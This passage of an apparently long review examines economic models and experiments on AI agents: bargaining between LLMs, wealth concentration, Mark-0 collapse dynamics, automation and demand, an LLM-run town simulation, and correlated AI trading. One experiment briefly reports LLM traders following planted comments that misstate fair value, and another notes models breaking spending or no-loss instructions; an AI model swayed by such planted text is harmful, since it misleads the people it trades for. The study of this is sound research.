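The two thresholds are not directly comparable, because σ² measures luck, which affects everyone, and ζ measures a systematic advantage for the rich. Papers also define "condensation" differently. *Bouchaud-Mézard model on a random network* (2012) uses it for the point where the variance of wealth becomes infinite. If everyone trades with everyone, that happens when J falls to σ², but Bouchaud and Mézard find no condensation in that same model.

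### Stronger and weaker negotiators

AI agents can also differ in computing power, model quality, information and speed. A rich agent can buy at least some of these, so it could gain the kind of advantage that ζ represents. Bargaining experiments give an idea of how large that advantage is.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 50 products and five buyer budgets, with up to 30 rounds of offers.

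The choice of seller affected discounts far more than the choice of buyer did. Against the weakest seller, GPT-3.5, the best and worst buyers obtained average discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discounts given by the best and worst sellers differed by 14.9 points. The larger gap between sellers may reflect their private knowledge of the cost as much as any difference in skill, and the design can't separate the two. In a separate test of six Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

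As sellers, most models earned about 9.6 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much. These ratios are large partly because GPT-3.5 earned so little. GPT-3.5 closed more deals than average at every budget, including the lowest, which was 20% below the seller's cost. Any deal at that budget must break either the buyer's spending limit or the seller's instruction not to sell at a loss. Some of the gap between strong and weak sellers may come from failing to follow instructions rather than from poor haggling.

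In Anthropic's marketplace for employees' belongings, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, gained roughly $2.50 an item over the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This advantage was about the same for buyers and sellers, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. Opus got an average of $3.64 more for the 44 items that it sold in one version of the market and Haiku sold in another. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have overestimated the price differences if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

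Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people can't tell that their agent is getting worse prices, they have little reason to replace it, and the gap could persist even where better models are affordable.

Slow bargaining reduces the gains available to both sides, whereas unequal bargaining moves money from one side to the other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had LLM agents negotiate supply contracts when some relevant information was private. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the possible gains before the cost of delay. After that cost, they kept 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for fully rational negotiators. The LLM agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the rational benchmark.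 Stronger and weaker model tiers differed clearly in how often and how quickly they agreed, but much less in the gains they kept after delay.

Speed can also help one agent at another's expense, for example by letting it take a bargain before others see it. Neither marketplace experiment could measure this, because Zhu and colleagues' agents took turns and Anthropic's program chose at random which agent acted next.

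### Whether an edge compounds

An agent with a bargaining advantage can still lose wealth if it stakes too much on each trade. In the yard-sale model, a poor agent that wins 52.5% of its tosses but stakes 20% of its wealth each time typically loses 1% per trade. If it can limit the stake to 5%, it typically gains 0.13%. A rich agent with the same skill gains without having to limit its stakes, because each trade already puts only a small part of its wealth at risk. Skill and wealth therefore reinforce each other even when wealth doesn't buy skill.

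The yard-sale model overstates the danger in one respect, because it treats every trade as a transfer, whereas people usually trade because both sides benefit. If each 20% bet also brought the poorer agent a gain worth 2% of its wealth, a win and a loss would multiply its wealth by 1.22 × 0.82, which is just over 1, so it would no longer typically lose wealth. Anthropic's participants may well have benefited from trading through Haiku even though they got worse prices. The experiments show that stronger models have an edge, but agents in both experiments were unable to spend their gains on a better model, so it is still an assumption that the edge would grow with wealth.

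### Five steps from human to AI production

In *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, Qian and Liu (2025) ask how AI affects total output when the population and resources are fixed. They start from a standard production formula, output = φN^α R^(1−α), where N is the number of workers, R the stock of resources, φ their efficiency and α the weight of labour. They then add AI in steps, using mostly Chinese data.

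| Model | What it contains | Result over 20 simulated years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People only | Constant output |
| 2 | AI that makes people more productive | Output 23.4% above Model 1 by year 20 |
| 3 | Model 2 plus network effects between AI agents | 0.15% above Model 2 in year 1, 0.40% in year 20 |
| 4 | AI agents that produce on their own | Above Model 2 from the start and growing faster |
| 5 | Model 4 plus network effects | Hardly different at first, with a widening gap |

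In Model 2, output is highest when people use 76% of the resources and AI uses 24%. Qian and Liu describe network effects as a key accelerator, but their own figures show a tiny effect. The formula multiplies output by 1 + 0.07p², where p is the number of AI agents per worker. With the published settings, this raises output by 0.28% in year 1 and 0.73% in year 20. These increases don't match the reported gains, but they are still below 1%.

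Qian and Liu's strong result for independent AI producers comes largely from how they set those producers' productivity. They fitted human productivity to China's economy in 2010, then credited AI agents with all the 2019 output that the 2010 level of human productivity couldn't explain. By their formula, AI produced about 40% of China's output in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Most of the AI productivity in the model must therefore be growth from other causes.

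Qian and Liu also divide resources equally among all people and equally among all AI agents, so no agent can get richer than others of its kind. No agent can go bankrupt either. The model can compare levels of output, but it can't show wealth concentrating or a market collapsing.

### When concentration stops trade

A very unequal economy can still function. In Bouchaud and Mézard's model, a few large fortunes coexist with steady trade, and individual agents move up and down over time. The oligarchy in Boghosian and colleagues' model is more rigid. If ζ is twice τ, one agent owns half of all wealth for as long as the rules stay the same, but the others still receive their share of the tax and keep trading. Similarly, the last firm left after a price war in The Crash could keep selling, because its customers' money didn't depend on the firms that had failed.

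Concentrated wealth makes a market collapse when the agents who need to buy can no longer pay and nothing restores their ability to do so. In the yard-sale model without a tax, this happens gradually as the poorer side's stake shrinks. *When does inequality freeze an economy?* (Jerico, Landes and colleagues, 2016) shows that trade can halt even when the poor still own property, if they have no cash.

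In one model, each agent's total wealth is fixed and follows a Pareto distribution. Agents hold this wealth as goods and cash, prices don't change, and nobody can borrow. The program repeatedly picks a good and offers it to a random agent, who buys it if they can afford it. Poorer agents soon convert nearly all their wealth into goods and can't buy more until they sell something, while the richest agents accumulate cash.

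Jerico and colleagues derive a formula for the share of attempted sales that succeed. With one type of cheap good, a very large population and total wealth 1.2 times the value of all goods, it gives these results:

| Pareto exponent | Wealth held by the richest 1% | Attempted sales that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 16% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 0.16% |
| 1.1 | 66% | About 4 in 10 million |

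Trade stops completely as the exponent approaches 1, whatever the ratio of wealth to goods, and nearly stops well before that. No goods have disappeared and total wealth hasn't changed, so someone who measured only total wealth would miss the failure.

Sellers without customers could cut their prices. If all prices halved and the exponent stayed at 1.2, the success rate would rise from 0.16% to about 2%, and the market would still barely function. Jerico and colleagues expect price cuts to increase inequality too, because cash keeps its value when prices fall and the richest hold most of it. They also argue that loans would help only for a while, since poor agents would pay interest to rich ones. They didn't simulate price cuts or loans, and their agents can't earn wages or produce anything new, the usual ways people without cash get some.

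They add that money given to the poorest agents would pass through many sales before reaching the richest, while money given directly to the richest would not restart trade. A single payment would help only until the richest had collected it, because money flows towards them.

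## Falling demand, credit limits and economy-wide collapse

The agents in Jerico and colleagues' market could get cash only by selling what they owned. Households that earn wages have another source of cash, but firms pay those wages out of what households spend. If firms cut staff, households lose income and buy less, and the lower sales give firms a reason to cut more staff.

This loop can stop before the economy collapses. Suppose 100 workers each bake one loaf a day, earn $1 and spend it on a loaf. If firms dismiss ten of them, output falls to 90 loaves and spending to $90, so firms still sell everything they make and have no reason to dismiss more workers or rehire the ten. Any level of employment can sustain itself in this economy, so small disturbances can determine which level it settles at.

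### Why firing faster than hiring can empty an economy

*Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models* (Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues, 2013) describes Mark-0, a simulated economy with several thousand firms and one pool of households. Each worker makes one unit of goods per period, which the researchers treat as a quarter of a year, and earns a wage of 1. Households set aside a fixed fraction of their savings and latest wages for spending, typically half, and divide it among firms using a logit rule that gives more to those with lower prices.

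Each firm then compares its output Y with the demand D for its goods:

- If demand is higher, the firm raises output by η₊(D − Y), provided it can find enough unemployed workers. If its price is below average, it also raises the price.
- If output is higher, the firm cuts it by η₋(Y − D). If its price is above average, it also cuts the price.

Prices change by a random amount each period, up to γ, which is usually 5% or 10%. The ratio of hiring speed to firing speed, R = η₊/η₋, largely determines whether the economy survives.

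To see why, suppose two firms have 100 workers each. One gets 110 orders and the other 90, so total demand equals total output. If firms close 30% of a gap when hiring and 50% when firing, the first hires three people and the second dismisses five. Total employment drops from 200 to 198, and the two lost wages reduce the next period's demand. If an imbalance of this size recurs every period, employment falls by 1% each time and reaches 37% of its starting level after 100 periods. If the two speeds are swapped, employment rises by 1% a period until everyone has a job.

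The change at the critical R is abrupt because R sets the direction of this drift. Employment drifts towards zero if R is just below the critical value and towards full employment if R is just above it, with no stable level in between. The drift can be very slow. If the two firms hire at 49% and fire at 50%, employment still falls to zero, but by only 0.05% a period, so it takes nearly 350 years to halve.

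In the full model, price differences between firms leave average demand slightly above output, so firms can fire a little faster than they hire without causing a collapse. For small price changes and slow adjustment, Gualdi and colleagues derive a critical value of

R_c ≈ 1 − γ(2 + β)² / (2(1 + β))

where β is how sharply buyers favour cheaper firms. With γ at 5%, R_c is 0.90 if buyers ignore prices and 0.87 if β is 2. Choosier buyers therefore make total collapse slightly less likely here, unlike in The Crash, where they could all rush to one firm.

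When the researchers let firms raise and cut wages, the threshold remained, and the economy still collapsed when R was too low. Prices rose at high employment and fell during a collapse.

### What the debt limit changes

The second important setting in Mark-0 is Θ, the debt limit. A firm can borrow without interest until it owes Θ times its payroll, and then it defaults. Either a healthy firm takes over the debt or households lose that much of their savings. New firms, funded by households, gradually replace the bankrupt ones.

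| Region | Hiring relative to firing | Debt limit | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unemployment | R below R_c | Any | Output and demand fall to almost nothing |
| Residual unemployment | R above R_c | Low | Steady bankruptcies keep some people out of work, up to half of them near R_c |
| Recurring crises | R above R_c | Medium | Nearly everyone works, but unemployment spikes at almost regular intervals |
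| Full employment | R above R_c | High | Nearly everyone works and few firms fail |

Above R_c, firms employ too many people and lose money on average, so they drift towards the debt limit. The total amount of money is fixed, so what firms lose ends up in households' savings and supports demand. When the limit is low, firms reach it one at a time and new firms replace them at a steady rate.

At a medium credit limit, many firms approach the limit together. The first failures wipe out some of the households' savings, households spend less, and the lost sales push more firms over the limit. After these failures, most firms restart with cash at about the same time, so they run into trouble together later. Gualdi and colleagues did not program these crises, and no outside shock sets them off. When the limit is high, households have enough savings to absorb the failures without spending much less.

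In simulations with R at 3, the crises disappeared when the chance that a failing firm's debt fell on households was 81% or less. They also disappeared when firms paid out at least a quarter of their profits and cash reserves to households. Emergency credit worked less well. Raising the credit limit Θ from 2 to 10 whenever unemployment passed 10% made the spikes in unemployment smaller but more frequent.

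Credit can also cause the imbalance between hiring and firing. Mark-0 is a simplified version of an older model called Mark I, where firms borrow less when interest rates are high. A firm that can't get a loan can't expand, but it can still dismiss workers. In one version of Mark I, unemployment was low at interest rates below 2.1%, but above that the economy eventually lost all its jobs. Between 2.1% and 3.1%, the collapse was so slow that average unemployment over the simulation looked moderate.

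### A central bank that reacts too strongly

The original Mark-0 had no central bank. Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2015), in *Monetary Policy and Dark Corners in a stylized Agent-Based Model*, added one that sets interest rates by a standard formula:

interest rate = normal rate + a × (inflation − target) + b × log(employment / target)

with a minimum of zero. The constants a and b measure how strongly the bank reacts. Higher rates make households save more and lead indebted firms to dismiss staff faster.

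A bank with moderate values of a and b brought inflation and employment close to their targets. Beyond a sharp threshold, the bank's reactions caused large swings in both, because the economy has several possible long-run states and a large change in interest rates can push it from one to another. The bank also reacts to averages over the last four or five periods, so it may still be raising rates after the economy has turned.

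This contradicts the standard models that central banks use, in which a credible threat of a strong response is enough to keep inflation on target. Bouchaud (2024), in *Navigating through Economic Complexity*, attributes the difference to rationality, since people in the standard models foresee the bank's response, while firms in Mark-0 follow rules of thumb. He adds that the same policy does more damage when the economy is already near a boundary. A real central bank would struggle to act on this, because nobody knows where the boundaries are.

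A temporary shock can also push Mark-0 into a lasting slump. Bouchaud describes simulations of a pandemic in which households spend less and workers produce less. After a three-month shock, the economy could recover even if households had cut the share of their money they spend by about half. When the shock lasted nine months, the economy avoided a prolonged crisis only if the cuts were very mild.

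### What Mark-0 leaves out

Mark-0's biggest omission is inequality among households. As Bouchaud acknowledges, the model treats them as a single pool of money, so the same loss of wages reduces spending by the same amount whether it falls on cleaners or surgeons. The model can't show what happens if the rich save most of their income, or if some households run out of money while others have plenty.

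Mark-0 also has no machines, innovation or growth. Labour is the only input, so a firm can't produce more with fewer people. Bouchaud warns that the rules describe a normal economy reasonably well but become unrealistic once the economy collapses, because people and governments would then behave differently. The model is therefore better evidence of how a collapse could begin than of how deep it would go.

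Even a stable version of the model takes about 200 periods to settle, or 50 years if a period is a quarter. Gualdi and colleagues note that hiring habits and laws would change during that time, so a real economy might never reach any of the four long-run outcomes. Both Mark-0 papers later appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and the four regions still appeared after many changes to the model's rules. The papers show that such collapses are possible in a plausible economy, but not that any actual economy is close to one.

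### Output that no longer pays wages

AI agents could break the link between output and wages that is built into Mark-0. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models an economy in which AI raises output while households' ability to buy it shrinks. Chen presents the model as a stress test, not a forecast.

Chen assumes that people spend 85% of income from work and 15% of income from capital. If s is the share of output that goes to workers, then

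consumption / output = 0.85s + 0.15(1 − s)

Workers in the United States get about 56% of output, which makes consumption 54% of output. If AI cut their share to 40%, consumption would fall to 43% of output, a drop of about a fifth if output stayed the same. Chen calls the gap between the growth of output and the growth of wages "Ghost GDP", because the statistics would include production that few households could afford to buy. The drop depends heavily on how much capital owners spend. Chen notes that studies put their spending at 30% to 40% of capital income, and at 35% consumption would fall by about an eighth.

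The second mechanism is a spiral. The workers' share changes according to

change in s = −(work AI takes over) − b × (shortfall in demand) + (new work for people)

where b measures how much further firms automate when weak sales squeeze their profits. If new work appears quickly enough, the workers' share holds steady or rises. Otherwise it either settles at a lower level or, if AI improves fast enough, falls to zero.

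The dividing line between those last two outcomes is the least well supported part of the paper. With Chen's settings and no new work, the published formula puts the line at an AI growth rate of 0.44, and new work would raise it. Yet Chen describes the most extreme simulation as past the line, though its rate is 0.40. The short proof also conflicts with the claim about the line, because in its formula faster replacement of workers makes the economy return to its steady state sooner. Chen leaves the full derivation to an online appendix.

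*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a simpler reason why firms might automate too much. In that model, a firm that replaces workers keeps the whole saving, but all firms share the resulting loss of sales. Suppose ten firms each pay one worker $50,000 a year, each worker spends $40,000 of that evenly across the ten firms, and an AI system can do the same job for $40,000 a year. A firm that automates saves $10,000 and loses $4,000 in sales, so it gains $6,000. If all ten automate, each saves $10,000 but loses $40,000 in sales. Even if every firm foresees this, each still does better by automating, whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement would not hold. The paper's solution is a tax on automation equal to the losses a firm imposes on others.

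Chen also expects AI to reduce the profits of firms that benefit when customers find it hard to compare offers. If AI agents compare offers for buyers, what travel-booking sites or consultancies can charge falls towards the cost of providing the service. Licensing rules give lawyers and financial advisers more protection.

The last mechanism is the one Mark-0 can't represent. The highest-earning fifth of the US population accounts for 47% to 65% of consumer spending, depending on the estimate, and includes many of the office workers whose tasks AI can do. With Chen's central figure of 59%, a 10% cut in this group's income would reduce total consumption by 5.9% if they cut spending in proportion, although many could draw on savings for a while.

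They also have large mortgages. In Chen's example, a borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments has a 2% chance of defaulting in a year. That chance rises to 18% if their income falls by 20%, and to 40% if it falls by 30%. Chen says this would cause a wider crisis only if the income losses were permanent and hit many borrowers at once, and lenders were unable or unwilling to renegotiate.

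### What the evidence shows so far

The formal results show what would follow if AI spreads quickly and governments respond slowly. Chen's evidence that this has started is much weaker. Across 22 groups of occupations, wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed to AI. But wages in those groups also grew more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI was available. The difference between the two periods is in the direction Chen expects, but it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). Employment shows no clear relation to exposure.

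Chen also cites a 36% fall since 1997 in the velocity of money, which is output divided by the money supply. Nearly all of that fall came before ChatGPT was released. By Chen's formula, the entire 19% decline in the workers' share since 1960 would lower velocity by only about 15%. Velocity also falls whenever the money supply grows faster than output, whoever earns the income.

Chen's simulations are projections from assumed settings. In 2,000 runs with randomly drawn settings, the typical outcome was benign, but about 14% of runs ended with demand more than 30% too low. That share depends on Chen's assumptions and is not the probability of a crisis. With rapid adoption, consumption falls by 5% to 12% over ten years. Chen compares this with the 5% fall in the 2007–09 recession, which took only 18 months.

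### How demand could recover

Economists can reply that the money a firm saves on wages still reaches someone who can spend it. In the example with ten firms, the $50,000 once paid to a worker now goes to an AI supplier, the firm's owners or, through lower prices, its customers. Demand falls only if the recipients spend less of it than the worker did.

If competition forces firms to pass on their savings as lower prices, people can buy more with the same pay. If a household's wage income and the prices it pays both fell by 10%, it could buy as much as before. Owners who don't consume their profits can invest them, which creates demand for buildings, equipment and the people who make them. Chen includes investment in total demand but leaves it out of the formula for velocity. Governments can also tax some of the gains and pay them to households. In Chen's simulations, large transfers that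 begin within six months keep the workers' share above 40%.

History supports this reply. Chen cites research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo showing that new kinds of work have roughly offset automation over long periods. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise US output by only about 0.7% to 1.6% over a decade, which would leave plenty of time to adjust.

These responses make a permanent shortage of demand unlikely, but they may not arrive in time to prevent a crisis. Chen argues that AI may do little to lower the cost of housing or healthcare, that mortgage payments don't fall with prices, and that new transfer programmes take one to three years to set up. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly the economy can adjust. Somebody also has to decide to change prices and wages, and in an AI economy that could be an agent.

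### A town run by 100 agents

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, tested how LLM agents respond to a change in demand. They put 100 of them in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 priced menu items. The agents work shifts, buy food and talk to one another, and those that own businesses can set prices and pay wages. Tourists bring in outside money, and a government account can add money to the economy or remove it.

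The main comparison is between two-week runs with few tourists and two-week runs with many, using eight or nine seeds for each. All amounts are in Nepalese rupees:

| | Few tourists | Many tourists |
|---|---|---|
| Tourist arrivals per hour | 0.5 | 6 |
| Tourist spending | 87,639 | 1,133,633 |
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 |
| Revenue per business with sales | 953 | 2,922 |
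| Wages paid | 260,389 | 267,459 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% |

Revenue rose 4.62-fold because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each earned about three times as much. Wages rose by only 3%, which could be chance, so they fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners repriced about a dozen items in both cases.

The businesses' extra revenue did not lead to more spending by residents. Tourists spent 1,046,000 rupees more and revenue rose by 1,048,000, so almost all of the increase came from tourists. The rest of the revenue, presumably from residents, stayed at just over 200,000. In a real tourist town, some of the revenue would normally reach workers, who would spend it at other local businesses.

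Regmi and colleagues also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen days later, these agents still had 96.7% of the money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the others, or 4% of the grant, and this difference could be due to chance. The researchers contrast this with people, who typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, but estimates for people usually cover months. At 200 rupees every 13 days, the agents would have spent 28% of the grant after three months, so the short measurement period may explain much of the difference.

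The same caution applies to wages and prices. Many real restaurants wouldn't reprice their menus or raise pay within two weeks of a busy season starting. The agents also used the tool for changing prices only about 18 times per run. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' passivity from the way the menus were set up. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, but didn't test this.

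Longer runs changed the picture for wealth. The table shows how closely agents' final wealth ranking matched their starting one (1 means an identical order) and how many agents moved to a different fifth of the distribution:

| Length | Runs | Match with starting ranks | Agents who changed fifth | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 |
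| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 |

If wealth were reshuffled at random, 80% of agents would move to a different fifth of the wealth ranking. The ranking therefore looked almost fixed after two weeks but was slowly changing, and wealth became slightly more equal instead of concentrating in a few hands. Every 12-week run showed more movement than every two-week run, so that part of the result is fairly solid, but the 26-week result comes from a single run.

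### How far to trust the town's figures

Regmi and colleagues checked their data unusually thoroughly. They accepted 91 of 98 runs. Six of the other seven failed because a third language model couldn't use the tools properly, and one fell just short of a preset minimum number of tourists. Two separate programs then checked the accepted runs. In every run, each agent's change in wealth exactly matched the sum of its recorded transactions. All runs passed 17 of the second program's 19 checks, and the researchers trace the failures in the other two to an outdated snapshot and a difference in how the programs counted tokens.

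Business wealth was 9.8 million rupees with few tourists and 14.9 million with many, a difference about five times as large as the extra tourist spending. The researchers don't explain where the other four million came from. They check total money against the sum of the agents' own balances, so the check wouldn't reveal an error in the businesses' accounts.

Accurate bookkeeping also doesn't mean that the agents behave like real shopkeepers, or like other AI agents. The tourism comparison and the cash grant used one model, Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers replaced it with gpt-oss-20b in the ordinary town, median wealth fell by 23% and tool failures in economic tasks more than doubled. Removing the agents' memory had no clear effect on the economy, though with only six pairs of runs, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

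The agents also kept sending invitations to talk even though at least 94% of them failed, mostly because the platform limited the number of conversations. Agents this slow to learn from failure may also be slow to notice that a busy restaurant could charge more.

### Sluggish without collapsing

An economy is sluggish when money moves slowly through it, and it collapses only if the slow movement sets off losses that cause further losses. In Mark-0's region of residual unemployment, the economy is sluggish without collapsing. Firms keep failing and many people have no job, but new firms replace the failed ones and output holds steady.

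The passivity that kept the town's workers from sharing in a boom also protected them from a slump. Businesses earned 78% less with few tourists than with many, yet they paid almost the same wages. Firms in Mark-0 would have dismissed staff, which could have started the spiral. The town's businesses absorbed the drop in revenue, and what they earned still covered the wages.

Without tourists, businesses would lose about 60,000 rupees every two weeks before any other costs, because residents spent roughly 200,000 in that time and earned 260,000 in wages. If the businesses' wealth really was 9.8 million and they could pool it, they could cover these losses for about six years. Some businesses would run out of money much sooner, and what happened next would depend on whether their owners cut wages, dismissed staff or kept paying until the money was gone. The longest run lasted 26 weeks and still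 had tourists.

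## Agents that all act alike

All 100 agents in the Lakeside simulation ran on one language model. If that model had tended to dismiss staff after a bad week, most owners would probably have done so at the same time. A crowd of traders is normally steadier than a single trader because their mistakes offset one another, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

### How many independent traders a crowd is worth

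Suppose N agents each buy somewhat more or less than they should. Let σ² be the variance of each agent's error, a measure of its typical size. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The N errors add up to a total with variance Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from pairs of agents that err together. Dividing by N² gives

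variance of the average error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With 1,000 independent agents, the variance is σ²/1,000. If each pair of agents has a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the variance is 0.2008σ², about 200 times as much. Adding agents shrinks only the term that contains N, so even a million agents can't bring the variance below ρσ².

Dividing σ² by the variance gives the number of independent agents that would be equally steady:

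| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Giving each copy of a model a different personality may not help much. Quantpedia's *Do LLM "Crowds" Produce Investment Signals?* describes a test in which LLMs picked shares while playing investors with different philosophies. Twenty-five personas gave essentially the same result as 100, and their consensus portfolio shared 92% of its holdings with the answer to a single neutral prompt. The personas may have disagreed, but averaging removed their differences and left the model's default opinion.

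### Correlation between different models

Different models can also behave alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged each model's trades over five runs of each scenario, then subtracted the part that a linear response to the price gap could explain.

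The remaining behaviour was correlated across models. Its variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. By the formula, averaging over a large number of such models reduces variance only about as much as averaging over two independent traders.

More capable models were more alike. In a regression of similarity on each pair's average score in a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and on whether both models came from the same company, only the score was significant. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause. The evidence for this is weak because their list has two models from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, too few to rule out a company effect.

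A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean more risk, either. The trades left over after the subtraction include reasonable reactions to trends and analysts' views, and a weak model's erratic answers are enough to lower its correlation with other models. The floor also depends on σ², the variance of each agent's error. If a better model raises ρ from 0.3 to 0.5 but halves σ², the floor drops from 0.30 to 0.25 times the old σ². Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both ρ and σ², but their main result concerns only ρ.

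Agreement among agents can be useful. In a simulated market for one share, replacing random traders with LLM traders kept the price closer to its true value, and the effect grew with the number of LLMs. The simulation then gave every agent eight comments a round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. Under these comments, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large with only LLM traders as with only random traders.

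The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so this result partly measures how readily they follow instructions. Each market contained copies of one model plus random traders, so the result doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have resisted better.

### How a common response becomes a forced sale

An agent with a mistaken opinion can wait for better information, but a fund that has borrowed money may have to sell at once. Suppose a fund owns $100 of shares, bought with $80 of debt and $20 of its own money. Its leverage, meaning its assets divided by its own money, is 5, and its rules require it to keep leverage at that level.

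If share prices fall by 5%, the shares are worth $95, the debt is still $80 and the fund's own money is down to $15. Leverage has risen to 6.3. To get back to 5, the fund can hold only $75 of shares, so it sells $20 of shares to repay debt. The sale is four times the loss. In general, it equals the loss multiplied by one less than the leverage target.

A single small fund can do this without moving the price. If many identical funds do it together, their sales lower the price further, which causes more losses and more sales. The outcome depends on how far the price falls for each dollar that every fund sells:

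| Price fall per $1 sold by every fund | Total sold per fund | Total price fall | Own money left per fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | 5.0% | $15.00 |
| 0.1% | $28.20 | 7.7% | $13.00 |
| 0.2% | $41.80 | 12.7% | $9.60 |

Each seller does what makes sense for itself, as firms do when they undercut each other. The funds will sell together if they hold the same shares and follow the same rule, even if they disagree about what the shares are worth.

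Markets can also collapse without borrowing. Kohli (2026) notes in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* that before the crash of October 1987, investors had $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, a strategy of using formulas to limit losses by selling as markets fell.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows how quickly automated selling can accelerate. Ross and colleagues estimate the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion and blame algorithms with similar rules of thumb. US regulators' joint investigation gave a larger role to one seller, whose program sold about $4 billion of stock-index futures at a rate tied to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders passed the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Prices began to recover after the exchange paused futures trading for five seconds. Because of that seller's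 role, the crash can't show what similar algorithms would have done on their own.

### A market with AI wealth advisers

Kohli asks whether AI financial advisers could recreate the conditions of 1987 among ordinary savers. He calls these advisers the "agentic wealth layer" and simulates them with an agent-based model of 20 shares and cash. Each trading day has four steps:

1. Each client's agent forms a view of every share. Part of the view is common to all language models, part is specific to the provider's model, and part is specific to the client.
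2. If the client talks to the agent that day, the agent updates the client's target portfolio. Clients are more likely to do so after a large market move.
3. An automatic risk check runs for every client. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility exceeds a target, and 30% halve them when the client's losses from the previous peak exceed 15%.
4. The agents trade the same day. Their combined orders move prices roughly in proportion to the square root of the orders' size, and the backlog of orders behind the move shrinks by 5% a day.

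Kohli took the underlying share returns from 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. The providers' market shares come from worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when the leading provider had 80.5%. The similarity between models, 0.48, comes from Ross and colleagues. Together with an assumed degree of personalisation, these settings give agents' views an average correlation of 0.49. The whole layer is therefore equivalent to about two independent investors, however many clients it has. Splitting the market among a very large number of equal providers would raise that only to 3.5.

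The share of the market that such agents manage is a guess, and Kohli tries values from 1% to 15%. Actual use is still limited. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers (by number of firms, not money managed) gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

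### Similar opinions and simultaneous selling

Kohli measures extreme losses as the five-day price fall caused by the agents that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. This fall grew from 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the risk.

Concentrating the market in fewer providers did not make these falls worse. An agent that favours one share usually buys it by selling another, so when agents have similar opinions, their clients end up holding the same companies, but the market as a whole doesn't change much. The whole market falls when many agents sell shares for cash at the same time, and in this model the automatic risk checks cause those sales.

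Kohli also compared the agents with a traditional automated adviser that uses the same opinions but reviews each client once a month, on staggered dates. At a 5% market share, the AI agents produced 1.82 times the extreme loss that the traditional adviser did. This estimate comes from three random seeds and has a margin of error of ±0.79, so it is more certain that the AI agents produced larger extreme losses than how much larger they were.

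Concentration did matter when one provider's model failed. Kohli simulated a single provider's model being wrongly pessimistic for five days. Prices fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the agents, 0.67% if it served 40%, and 0.19% if it served 10%. If all providers made the same mistake, prices fell by about 1.2% to 1.3% regardless of concentration.

The separation between opinions and selling is partly built into the model. A client's provider affects only the agent's views, while the risk checks are formulas that are the same for every provider, so switching providers can't make the checks less alike. If LLM agents decided when to move clients into cash, copies of one model might all do so on the same day, and concentration could then cause market-wide selling. Kohli's agents follow rules and contain no language models, so the simulation can't test this.

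### When the multiplier matters

Kohli derives a multiplier for synchronised selling. Suppose a price fall of 1% makes agents sell enough to cause a further fall of κ%. That fall causes another of κ²%, and so on, so the original fall grows by a factor of

1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1 − κ)

The fall doubles at κ = 0.5 and grows fivefold at κ = 0.8. At κ = 1 or above, the series has no limit.

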